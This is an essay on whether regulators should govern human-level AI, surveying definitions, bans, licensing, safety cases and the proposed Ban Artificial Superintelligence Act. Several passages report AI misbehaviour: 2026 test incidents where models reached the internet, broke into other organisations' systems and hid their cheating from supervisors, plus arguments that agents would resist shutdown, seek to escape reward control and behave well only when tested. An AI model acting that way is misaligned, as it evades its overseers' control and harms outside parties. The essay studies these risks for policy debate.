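# Should regulators govern the creation of human-level AI, and what could they do?

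## Human-level AI and the tools a regulator has

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person can. Several large companies are trying to build it, and governments are debating whether a regulator should control that work before it succeeds or step in only after something has gone wrong. Lawyers and computer scientists were already debating this around 2010, when few officials were interested, and people still disagree on the same points.

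### What counts as human-level

Published definitions of human-level AI differ considerably. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) used "strong AI" to mean machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), which works on the safety of advanced AI, counted any machine that can adapt to a very wide range of situations and consistently reach its goals in them, much as the chess computer Deep Blue could play to win from any position. This definition makes no comparison with humans. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) gives the strictest definition of the three. It requires a machine to learn, edit its own code, act autonomously, and solve new and complex problems at least as well as humans could.

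Suppose a company builds a system that can answer any question a good lawyer or engineer could, but that works only when somebody types a request and cannot alter itself. McGinnis's definition of strong AI would probably include it. The Millennium Project's definition would not, because the system neither acts on its own nor edits its code. Under MIRI's definition, we could not tell until someone had given the system a goal to pursue in unfamiliar surroundings. So a regulator whose powers began at "AGI" would gain them at different times, and over different machines, depending on which definition legislators had adopted. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) described the same problem with the word "intelligence", on which even experts had no agreed definition. He thought any legal definition would cover too much or too little, but this did not worry him much because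 legislatures and courts have always had to work with imprecise words.

Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds people in most intellectual fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Scherer cites for the term, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The Millennium Project instead defines superintelligence as an AGI that develops its own purposes, outside human understanding or control. Since September 2026, US executive-branch documents have used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the phrase in an official US text may refer to ordinary software.

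Many writers treat human-level AI and superintelligence as one problem because they expect the second to follow soon after the first. I. J. Good made the argument for this in 1965, and *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012) uses it as a premise. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems with little human involvement, is now called recursive self-improvement. Nobody has shown that it would run quickly, and each step might get harder or have to wait for new hardware. But if it did run quickly, a regulator who waited for human-level AI to appear would have very little time to do anything about what came next.

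Lawmakers would struggle to write rules for human-level AI, which may not exist, so most proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A company that builds one is called a frontier developer. Lawmakers often identify these models by the amount of computation used in training, for instance 10^25 arithmetic operations, which is only a rough measure of ability.

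### From ban to fine

A regulatory body, or agency, is an office of specialists that a legislature creates by law to oversee some activity, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The legislature sets the agency's purpose and the limits of its powers. The agency writes the detailed rules, checks whether firms follow them and penalises those that do not. Scherer proposed a similar division of the work on AI. Legislatures would set the guiding principles because they have democratic legitimacy. Agencies would fill in the substance because they can hire technical experts and act before harm occurs. Courts would decide who pays once an AI system has hurt somebody.

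An agency's tools differ mainly in when they take effect, and a ban takes effect earliest. Governments have agreed by treaty not to develop chemical or biological weapons, and Yampolskiy and Fox cite those prohibitions as a precedent for banning dangerous AI research. Under a ban, the regulator does not have to make fine judgements about which projects are safe. But a ban also gives up any benefits of what it forbids, and it does little if the regulator cannot find violators.

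Under a licensing or pre-approval system, an activity is forbidden until a public body permits it. An American drug company, for example, must take evidence to the FDA before it tests a new compound on people and again before it sells the drug. A licence for AI could likewise apply at the start of training or at release, and the choice matters a great deal. A safety standard is less restrictive. Anyone may go ahead without permission as long as the product meets a set requirement, such as seat belts in cars. The regulator need not inspect every car model in advance, but somebody must already know what makes a car safe and be able to write it down.

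All of these are advance regulation, rules that apply before any harm has happened. Audits and inspections are too, and they check whether a firm does what it claims. In an audit, an outside party does the checking, as accountants do with a listed company's books. The main weakness is that the company often chooses and pays the auditor. In an inspection, officials come in themselves, sometimes unannounced, as health inspectors do in restaurant kitchens. An AI audit would check whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether its controls work.

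Incident reporting and emergency orders are tools for when something goes wrong. Incident reporting is a duty to tell a public body about a safety failure within a set time. Airlines have to report accidents and certain near misses, so every other operator of the same aircraft can learn from them. An emergency order lets the regulator stop an activity at once. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in less than five months had killed everyone on board both planes. For AI, such an order could suspend a model's training, its release, or a company's internal use of it. An emergency order can come too late to prevent harm, as it did with the 737 MAX, which was grounded only after the second crash.

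A fine comes last, and its main use is to deter other firms. A company that saves $10 million by skipping a safety test, with a one-in-ten chance of being caught, comes out ahead on average if the fine is below $100 million.

Courts can also impose liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, as when a driver whose brakes failed sues the manufacturer. Nobody has to predict which products will be dangerous, and firms that expect lawsuits have a reason to be careful without any official telling them how. But a lawsuit needs an identifiable defendant who can pay and a victim who is around to sue. Scherer adds two difficulties peculiar to AI. A system that acts autonomously may do things its designers could not have foreseen, which makes it harder to blame them, and its parts may come from dozens of people who never dealt with one another. He thought rules that work only after the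 event might be useless against a catastrophic risk.

Scherer's own scheme combines the tools. An agency would certify AI systems as safe, but certification would be voluntary. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified ones would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. This would give companies a financial reason to seek certification. The scheme works as long as a company fears bankruptcy more than delay and the harm is small enough for money to compensate.

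### Review boards, grants and the garage

Yampolskiy and Fox made one of the earliest concrete proposals for controlling AI research. They wanted boards like the institutional review boards that universities have had since the 1970s, which must approve research on human subjects before it starts. A board of experts would read each AI research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, or might lead to a general intelligence. Research in the second group would face measures ranging from supervision to funding limits to a complete ban. Yampolskiy and Fox conceded that university boards have little formal power to enforce their decisions, but argued that the boards had still changed how researchers behave. They also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for recombinant DNA experiments and ruled some experiments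 out. Scientists had largely followed those rules, even though breaking them would have given them a competitive advantage.

The proposal has two weak points. First, university researchers submit research proposals because they need permission and grants, and a company spending its own money needs neither. Second, narrow work turned out to be hard to distinguish from general work in advance. Today's general-purpose models came from training a program to predict the next word in a text, a task that sounds about as narrow as spellchecking.

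McGinnis, a law professor, thought control of this kind was hopeless. Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, had called on humanity to give up the technologies that might lead to strong AI and suggested that scientists swear an oath to do so. McGinnis replied that many would refuse the oath, that governments would not let their own scientists keep it, and that even a willing scientist could not tell which discoveries would matter. His main objection was that compliance would be too hard to verify. Inspectors struggle to police nuclear weapons even though a bomb takes heavy infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas strong AI can be reached by many routes and the research "can be done in a garage". He also argued that a country that gave up strong AI would hand the advantage to the worst governments.

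He wanted public money for "friendly AI" instead, meaning human-like cognitive ability that will not decide on its own to harm people. Since the government could not define that goal precisely enough for a prize or a set of rules, panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose among projects, as the US National Institutes of Health do in medicine. The programme would start small. If the friendly projects kept a lead in computing power, they could later help guard against unfriendly ones.

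Mohit Kaushal and Scott Nolan reached a similar conclusion five years later in Brookings' *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They wrote that regulation works where officials can identify the actors and understand what they do, whereas an AI project seemed to need "only computers, electricity, engineers and caffeine". They also argued that complying with rules takes time, so regulation slows the teams that obey and leaves the evaders ahead, which would be a terrible result if the first superhuman AI ends up dominating the rest. They preferred voluntary safety standards and, above all, public funding for projects judged both safe and beneficial, possibly on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They acknowledged that, to attract good teams, the reward would have to be far larger than what those teams could earn elsewhere. Given what private firms now spend on AI, a grant programme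 seems unlikely to manage that.

Scherer accepted much of the garage argument. He wrote that AI research can be hard to regulate because it needs little visible infrastructure, its contributors may be scattered across the world, its components may come from separate projects that never coordinated, and its inner workings may be opaque. He thought McGinnis had overstated the resources required, since anyone with a laptop could contribute to open-source code. But he denied that the most important work would happen that way. Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, one of its more than a dozen AI and robotics acquisitions in two years, and the other big technology firms had large projects too. If the main advances came from large, visible companies, regulators could find them as easily as they had found car makers and chemical plants. He wrote that this would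 be especially true if computing power proved crucial.

Training a frontier model now takes data centres that only a few companies and governments can afford, so Scherer was right about who builds the strongest systems. But some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and a person can modify one of those almost anywhere. Evasion also remains a worry, since a company or government abroad can openly ignore a national rule.

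The early writers also disagreed about timing. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, but they did not think that throttling development was the only alternative to recklessness. They expected governments to act only after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that clearly made human-level AI believable to the public. According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, an overview on the discussion site LessWrong, they reasoned that full human-level AI might follow soon after such a moment, while treaty negotiations would take considerably longer. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, observed that rules for food, drugs, cars and aircraft have typically followed disasters, and wanted AI to be an exception. They also drew attention to a neglected part of Elon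 Musk's call that year for an AI regulator, which was that it should first find out what was going on and only then make rules.

In *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, published in The Regulatory Review, the bioethicist Moreno (2019) asked what role regulatory regimes "should, or could" play in the run-up to a machine with human-like intelligence. He noted that scientists who put human neurons into a monkey embryo were heavily regulated, in case they accidentally made a "smart" animal, while engineers working towards a smart machine faced no regulation. He suggested industry standards modelled on the review of drug trials, with a body like the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to verify them. The commission's best-known remedy is the recall, and Moreno doubted that a recall would help once a machine had overtaken its makers.

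Moreno also wrote in 2019 that no AI was able to modify its own software, which is out of date. In late 2026 the strongest models can complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, though not reliably. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, use their own models for part of the research on the next ones, with people still setting the direction. Such systems can also do damage. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether any of this amounts to human-level AI depends on the definition, and forecasts of when a machine will meet everyone's definition still range from a few years to several decades. But AI has begun to do the tasks that Good's argument depended on, those involved in building better AI. A handful of known companies are building these systems, so a regulator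 who wanted to act in advance would at least know which companies to approach.

People now give four main answers to the question of what regulators should do about human-level AI. Some would forbid anyone to build superintelligence, or even human-level AI, until its makers have shown that it is safe. Others would have a public body approve each project before training or release. A third group would require no permission, but would make developers disclose what they are doing, submit to outside audits and stop if ordered to. The rest would leave development alone and use the law against the harms that AI actually causes.

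## The case for a ban until safety is shown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the statement in a draft bill to halt the building of new AI data centres. The bill named among the statement's supporters Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed. He said this was not a ban in the usual sense, since it only required adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might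 cause human extinction.

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody can yet show that a system more capable than people would stay under human control, and that people might be unable to repair the damage if it did not. They conclude that anyone who wants to build such a system should have to show that it is safe, and that the law should forbid building it until someone does.

### Why the builder would have to prove it

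Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually find the line responsible for a fault. AI developers write only the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and they cannot read the result as they would read a program. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), both of MIRI, rely heavily on this point. They argue that a model's good scores in training are little evidence of what it would pursue with far more power. They expect that it would pursue something nobody intended and that everyone would die as a result. Bengio and Russell also take the danger very seriously but are far less certain of that outcome.

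Russell has a well-known example of how a harmless goal could make a machine resist control. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024), including Russell, based a policy proposal on similar reasoning in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science*. They were worried about long-term planning agents, systems that choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Suppose a company trains such an agent with rewards and can withhold them at any time. An agent that plans well enough will work out that it would collect more rewards if people could no longer withhold them.

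Cohen and colleagues argued that testing the agent before release would probably fail. If the agent has no chance of escaping and is clever enough to notice this, it will behave well and the testers will learn very little. If it has a real chance to escape, the test is as dangerous as release. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them. This ban is narrower than the Statement's, because it would not cover a system that answered questions brilliantly but pursued no goals of its own.

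Recent accidents give the worry about control some support. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists several from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the internet during testing and broke into other organisations' systems. Controls are poor today, even for models that are still worse than people at many things. But human error played a part (Meta's model got online because of a misconfigured test), and a stronger model might come with better controls. Cohen and colleagues' argument about rewards is also theoretical. They describe a very good planner that pursues only its reward, and nobody knows how closely future systems will resemble one.

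The case for a ban does not require a high probability of disaster, because its supporters think the disaster would be permanent. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators could ground the remaining aircraft while engineers fixed the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares compare building a superintelligence with launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on Earth, but the conditions that matter begin after launch, when nobody can reach it to make repairs. Similarly, every system tested before a superintelligence exists is too weak to overpower people, so the first system that could do so is also the first real trial. If that trial went badly enough, no regulator would be left to shut down the system or fine its maker.

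How much this justifies depends on what one counts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a superintelligence built now had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of research would cut the chance to 1 per cent. With eight billion people alive, waiting would save 320 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die every year, so a superintelligence that prevented well over half of those deaths from the start would save more lives than waiting. Ban supporters would reply that the benefits would still come after a delay, whereas extinction would also rule out every later generation, and that the people at risk never agreed to the gamble. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the real percentages.

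The last step in the argument is to shift the burden of proof to developers. Most activities are allowed until someone shows they are harmful, but in a few dangerous fields, such as new drugs, the law already requires proof of safety first. Casar, a sponsor of the American bill, told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The comparison with drugs is useful for deciding who should carry the burden, but less useful for working out how they could meet it, because a drug company can start with a small dose in a few volunteers, whereas ban supporters think there is no similarly limited way to test superintelligence.

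### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have put these ideas into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both bills went to committee and neither has become law.

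Press accounts define what the Act would ban in different ways, and so do the sponsors' own summaries. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill in early September, their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined artificial superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release on introducing the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government, whatever its other abilities.

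The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" narrows the ban considerably. The September 3 wording would have covered human-level AI, but under the later wording, a machine that matched people without exceeding them would fall outside the performance test. MeriTalk reported the earlier version, so its readers would have thought the ban was much broader than the press release supports.

The Act would also ban systems with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that Casar stressed at the launch that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. So the sponsors want to stop the process that might lead to superintelligence as well as superintelligence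 itself.

The pause would cover far more systems than the ban. It would apply to any "advanced" system, which the House bill generally defines as one whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this figure every year. Roughly a month of computing on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which developers were buying in 2023, could reach that threshold. According to The Standard, during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further, usually for a particular purpose) a covered system, or deploy one that was not already out. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

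After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A scientific board would advise the department. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system removed from the internet, altered or disabled.

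People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The government could also force companies to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A company cannot budget for a prison sentence as it can for a fine, but the threat works only by deterring people before a disaster.

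Some people inside the industry support such a ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters. The engineer, Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. These endorsements show that some well-informed people are frightened, but not how common that view is among their colleagues, because the sponsors chose whom to present.

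Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes a similar proposal in Britain, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. The American sponsors also want their government to pursue international agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a domestic pause without such agreements because rivals abroad could carry on.

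### A pause, a department and a prohibition

After the November 2026 midterm elections, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called in one post for a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, objected that people were treating separate proposals as one. The objection is fair, because someone could support any one of them without the others.

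A pause allows more time. In 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. It did not ask for a permanent ban. A department could start work without a pause. A prohibition would stop the department from approving a superintelligence, whatever paperwork a developer submitted. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

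Neither the Act's pause nor its prohibition would end on the terms the Statement sets for its ban. The pause would end once the department had its staff and its rules, even if scientists knew no more about controlling a superintelligence than they do now. The prohibition has no end date, so Congress would have to pass another law to remove it.

Tying the pause to staffing also gives a lot of power to whoever appoints the staff. A president could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty, or cut it short by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. The sponsors could reply that legislators can't write detailed safety rules and have to hand the work to somebody. Still, a fixed date or a test of the rules' quality would make the pause harder to manipulate.

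### Could anyone recognise a banned system in advance?

Suppose a company sets out to build a better programming assistant and finds, after training, that the model also beats specialists in law, chemistry and thirty other fields. The press-release wording does not settle whether this model is a superintelligence, because it does not specify which domains count, how many make "most", or whether the comparison is with an average person, the best expert or a large organisation. The company also could not have settled the question before training, because developers often discover what a model can do only by trying it out. The alternative test, whether a system could disempower humanity, is even harder to apply, because nobody could safely run the decisive experiment.

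The sponsors can reasonably answer that the definition does not have to work alone. The compute trigger would stop large training runs during the pause, and afterwards companies would have to submit their plans before development. The ban on precursors is also meant to catch dangerous projects earlier. Prison would be for people who acted recklessly, so an engineer who took sensible precautions but was surprised by the result would have a defence. Scherer's point about legal definitions also helps the sponsors, since courts often work with vague terms.

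This answer is most convincing during the pause, when size alone determines whether a system is allowed. Once the department starts approving large systems, its officials must predict which ones will exceed people in most domains, and the definition would give them little help. Cohen and colleagues offer a criterion that is easier to check, because a regulator can ask how a developer plans to train a system before it exists. If the plan is to reward the system for reaching distant goals, the developer is building a long-term planning agent. But developers already train their best models to carry out long tasks by themselves, so such a rule could cover ordinary commercial products unless the regulator also had a good way to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable".

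### Models that people already use

The 10^25 threshold would cover models already on sale. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice that much computation, and most leading models since then have taken more. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The sponsors could have chosen a higher one. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for "advanced" AI at 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation.

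That would not necessarily take ChatGPT away from anyone. As The Standard describes it, the pause would stop companies from deploying unreleased systems and from changing existing ones, so models that were already public could apparently stay in service unchanged. Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke with some enthusiasm about medical breakthroughs. Supporters can therefore argue that the pause would freeze the most advanced systems and leave most useful software alone. But if users found a new way to make a released model give dangerous advice, its developer might be unable to retrain it to refuse, unless the law or the department made an exception for repairs.

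The ban on precursors could also cover existing systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. If this shows a capacity to deceive humans, the ban would cover a current system that nobody claims is a superintelligence.

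Under the sponsors' plan, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might avoid a ban by fixing its model. That might work for a single skill, such as evading a shutdown command. Deception is harder to remove, because a model that can write a convincing con artist for a novel already has much of the ability needed to deceive people. Ban supporters could accept this and conclude that such models should not be sold. But the Act would then withdraw products that millions of people use, and the sponsors ought to defend that openly.

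### What would lift the ban?

The Statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus and public buy-in, but does not specify who would decide when either had been met. Scientists seem far from consensus. Some prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, reject the claim that advanced AI threatens humanity, while Hinton and Bengio think that it might. A small group could keep the ban in place forever unless "broad" consensus allows for some dissenters, in which case somebody would have to decide how many.

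It is also unclear what could persuade them. A long record of good behavior by weaker systems would help, but by Cohen and colleagues' reasoning it would not establish how a stronger system would behave when it had a real chance to escape. Researchers might learn to read a model's goals directly from its internal numbers, or prove mathematically that some design has certain limits. Bengio has proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and so would lack the motive that worries him in agents. None of these has yet produced the kind of proof that the ban would require.

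So the ban might never end. Its supporters accept this. They argue that nobody should drive across a bridge until engineers can show it will hold, however hard that is to show. I think this is right if the danger is as large as they believe, but it makes the conditions for lifting the ban less important than they first appear. Someone who supports a ban "until" safety is shown should be prepared for it to last decades.

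A ban could also make evidence about safety harder to collect. Much research on control involves fine-tuning large models and watching how their behaviour changes, which the Act's pause would apparently stop. Supporters can answer that researchers could still experiment on smaller models and study existing large ones without altering them. That would allow a good deal of useful work, but it would not test whether methods that control a weak system still control a stronger one, which is the question that matters most to supporters. An exemption for supervised safety research would help with that.

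Public buy-in is easier to imagine. The Act's prohibition is permanent, so only Congress could end it, by repealing it, and a repeal vote by elected representatives is about as good a measure of public consent as a democracy has. Scientists could present their evidence to Congress, and voters could punish members who got it wrong. Meanwhile, the department would judge advanced systems short of superintelligence one at a time, and many people who reject a ban would be content with that part of the plan alone.

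## The case for government approval before training or release

Supporters of government approval would let companies keep developing more powerful AI, including human-level AI, but require them to get a public body's permission to start a large training run, release the finished model, or both. A check before release protects the public from a bad product, and one before training guards against a system that could do damage while it is still inside the company.

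Supporters think someone other than the developer should decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model loses money every week it delays release, so its managers are badly placed to judge whether the model is safe. Officials who must approve a model can ask for more evidence and wait for it, whereas officials who can only issue fines have to find the harm, prove who caused it and win in court, by which time the model may have millions of users. Approval is also more flexible than a ban, because officials could allow a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and refuse one that plans cyberattacks without first settling whether superintelligence can ever be safe.

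### From Altman's testimony to the present

The idea became prominent in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He suggested testing for particular dangers, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises OpenAI, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for risky uses of AI instead.

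Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) developed the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that frontier models are unusually hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is public, and the abilities spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. They wanted safety standards, a register to show regulators who was building what, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing was the strongest enforcement method they considered. They thought it made sense only for the riskiest AI and might be excessive for the models of 2023. Someone who accepts that reasoning could support licensing now that models have broken into other organisations' computers.

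Congress has not passed a licensing law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results, but not to get permission, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. S. 5616, a bill introduced in December 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power, but it did not pass. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, is based on the premise that AI is advancing towards human-level ability in nearly every field. It would set up a federal testing programme whose stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules.

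Altman has also changed his tone. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him what a heavy-handed system of prior approval would do to America's chances in the AI race, and he said it would be disastrous. He may have been objecting only to a badly designed system, not to every licence, but supporters of approval could no longer cite him as an ally without qualification.

### How a drug or a reactor gets permission

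A drug company first tests a new compound on cells and animals. It sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, which may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. In phase 1, usually 20 to 100 people take the drug, mainly so that doctors can find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and gives a first idea of whether the drug works. In phase 3, often with thousands of patients, researchers compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company and the agency normally agree beforehand on what to count, such as how many patients in each group have a heart attack within two years. The company then submits all the results, and the FDA's doctors and statisticians, who often rerun the analysis themselves, decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the proposed use. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win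 approval.

A nuclear plant in the United States has traditionally needed a construction permit and a separate operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. To get the permit, the company submits its design and an analysis of accidents the plant must survive, such as a broken pipe that drains away the cooling water. The commission's engineers check the analysis, an independent committee of experts reviews it, and the commission holds a hearing. As the plant nears completion, the company files a final analysis and must show that it built what it promised. Some criteria are numerical, such as the requirement that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius) in the broken-pipe accident. Once the plant is running, government inspectors work there permanently.

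In both systems, officials use a test that specialists accept to judge a fixed product against a measurable outcome. The company must supply the proof.

A finished AI model is in one respect an ideal fixed product, because it is a file, and an official could check that the file a company releases exactly matches the one it submitted. But what the model can do also depends on the software around it. The same model might answer questions in a chat window, or it might spend hours running programs and logging in to websites by itself. Developers also retrain their models often. And while the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, people use a general-purpose model in thousands of ways its developer never thought of.

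AI has no agreed safety test. Developers check models for dangerous skills, but the results are unreliable, and specialists have not agreed on a score above which a model is too dangerous to release. Cohen and colleagues also worried that a sufficiently clever agent would behave better because it was being tested, which a drug in a trial cannot do.

The outcome is also harder to measure. A trial can count heart attacks, but no AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that officials most want to prevent, and they could hardly run an experiment to see how often one occurs. They can measure substitutes, for example by having researchers give laboratory tasks to two groups of beginners, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare the results. This would indicate whether the model helps beginners, but the risk also depends on how many people want to make a weapon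 and how well others can stop them.

A legislature can move the burden of proof to AI companies by passing a law. But if nobody knows what counts as proof, officials would have to approve every application or reject them all.

Requiring permission before training raises a further difficulty, because nobody can calculate from a training plan everything the model will be able to do, in the way that engineers can calculate from a reactor's drawings how hot its fuel will get in an accident. Regulators could still judge the company by asking how it would stop thieves from stealing the model, whether its test computers are cut off from the internet, who has authority to halt the run, and at what stages it would stop to test. Governments already regulate laboratories that handle dangerous germs in much this way, by checking the building, staff and procedures. This seems the most practical form of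 training licence, though a careful company could still produce a dangerous model.

### Safety cases

Many researchers propose the safety case as a substitute for the missing test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator had to identify the major hazards on its own installation and argue that it had them under control, instead of only following a list of rules. That approach suits AI because it does not require one test that fits every product.

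Suppose a developer wants to release a model and claims that it will not help anyone cause a large blackout. The developer would break this into smaller claims, each of which would need its own evidence. For example, it might claim that the model cannot find new flaws in the software that runs power grids, and that skilled testers spent a month trying to make it do so and failed. A reviewer could then challenge a specific claim, perhaps by asking whether the testers gave the model the tools that a real attacker would use.

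Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer might make into four kinds. The simplest is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. A developer could also argue that outside controls, such as monitoring and restricted access, would stop a capable system from causing one, or that the system is trustworthy and would not cause one although it could. For much more powerful AI, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned people's trust. Inability is the easiest of these to test, but developers will lose that argument as their models approach human-level ability. A safety case for human-level AI would have to rest on control or trustworthiness, where the evidence is much weaker, so safety cases work best for less worrying systems.

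Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the plane's safety case full of errors and concluded that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the plane was safe because it had flown for years. An AI developer has a stronger motive than most to assume its system is safe. The regulator would need staff who could find the mistakes, and it would need to decide what "safe enough" means. For ordinary industrial hazards, British regulators generally treat a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death as the most a member of the public should bear. No government has set such a figure for AI, and nobody can yet calculate a model's risk precisely enough to compare with one.

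Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024) made this kind of objection to licensing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They doubted that officials had the technical criteria or the institutions to run a licensing system well, and argued that proposals for regulating AI tend to hide conflicts between their goals. For instance, a rule that keeps dangerous models away from criminals may also prevent small companies and researchers from using helpful ones.

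Supporters can reply that other regulators began before their tests were ready. A 1938 law made American drug companies apply to the FDA before selling a new drug, but it required evidence only of safety. Congress did not require evidence of effectiveness until 1962. Commercial reactors had been running for more than a decade when the government adopted the fuel temperature limit in its present form. In both fields, the approval requirement gave officials and companies a reason to develop better tests. I think this is a good answer for moderately risky models, where officials can learn from a mistake. It is much weaker for human-level AI, whose first failure might be permanent.

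### Voluntary access and a nineteen-day shutdown

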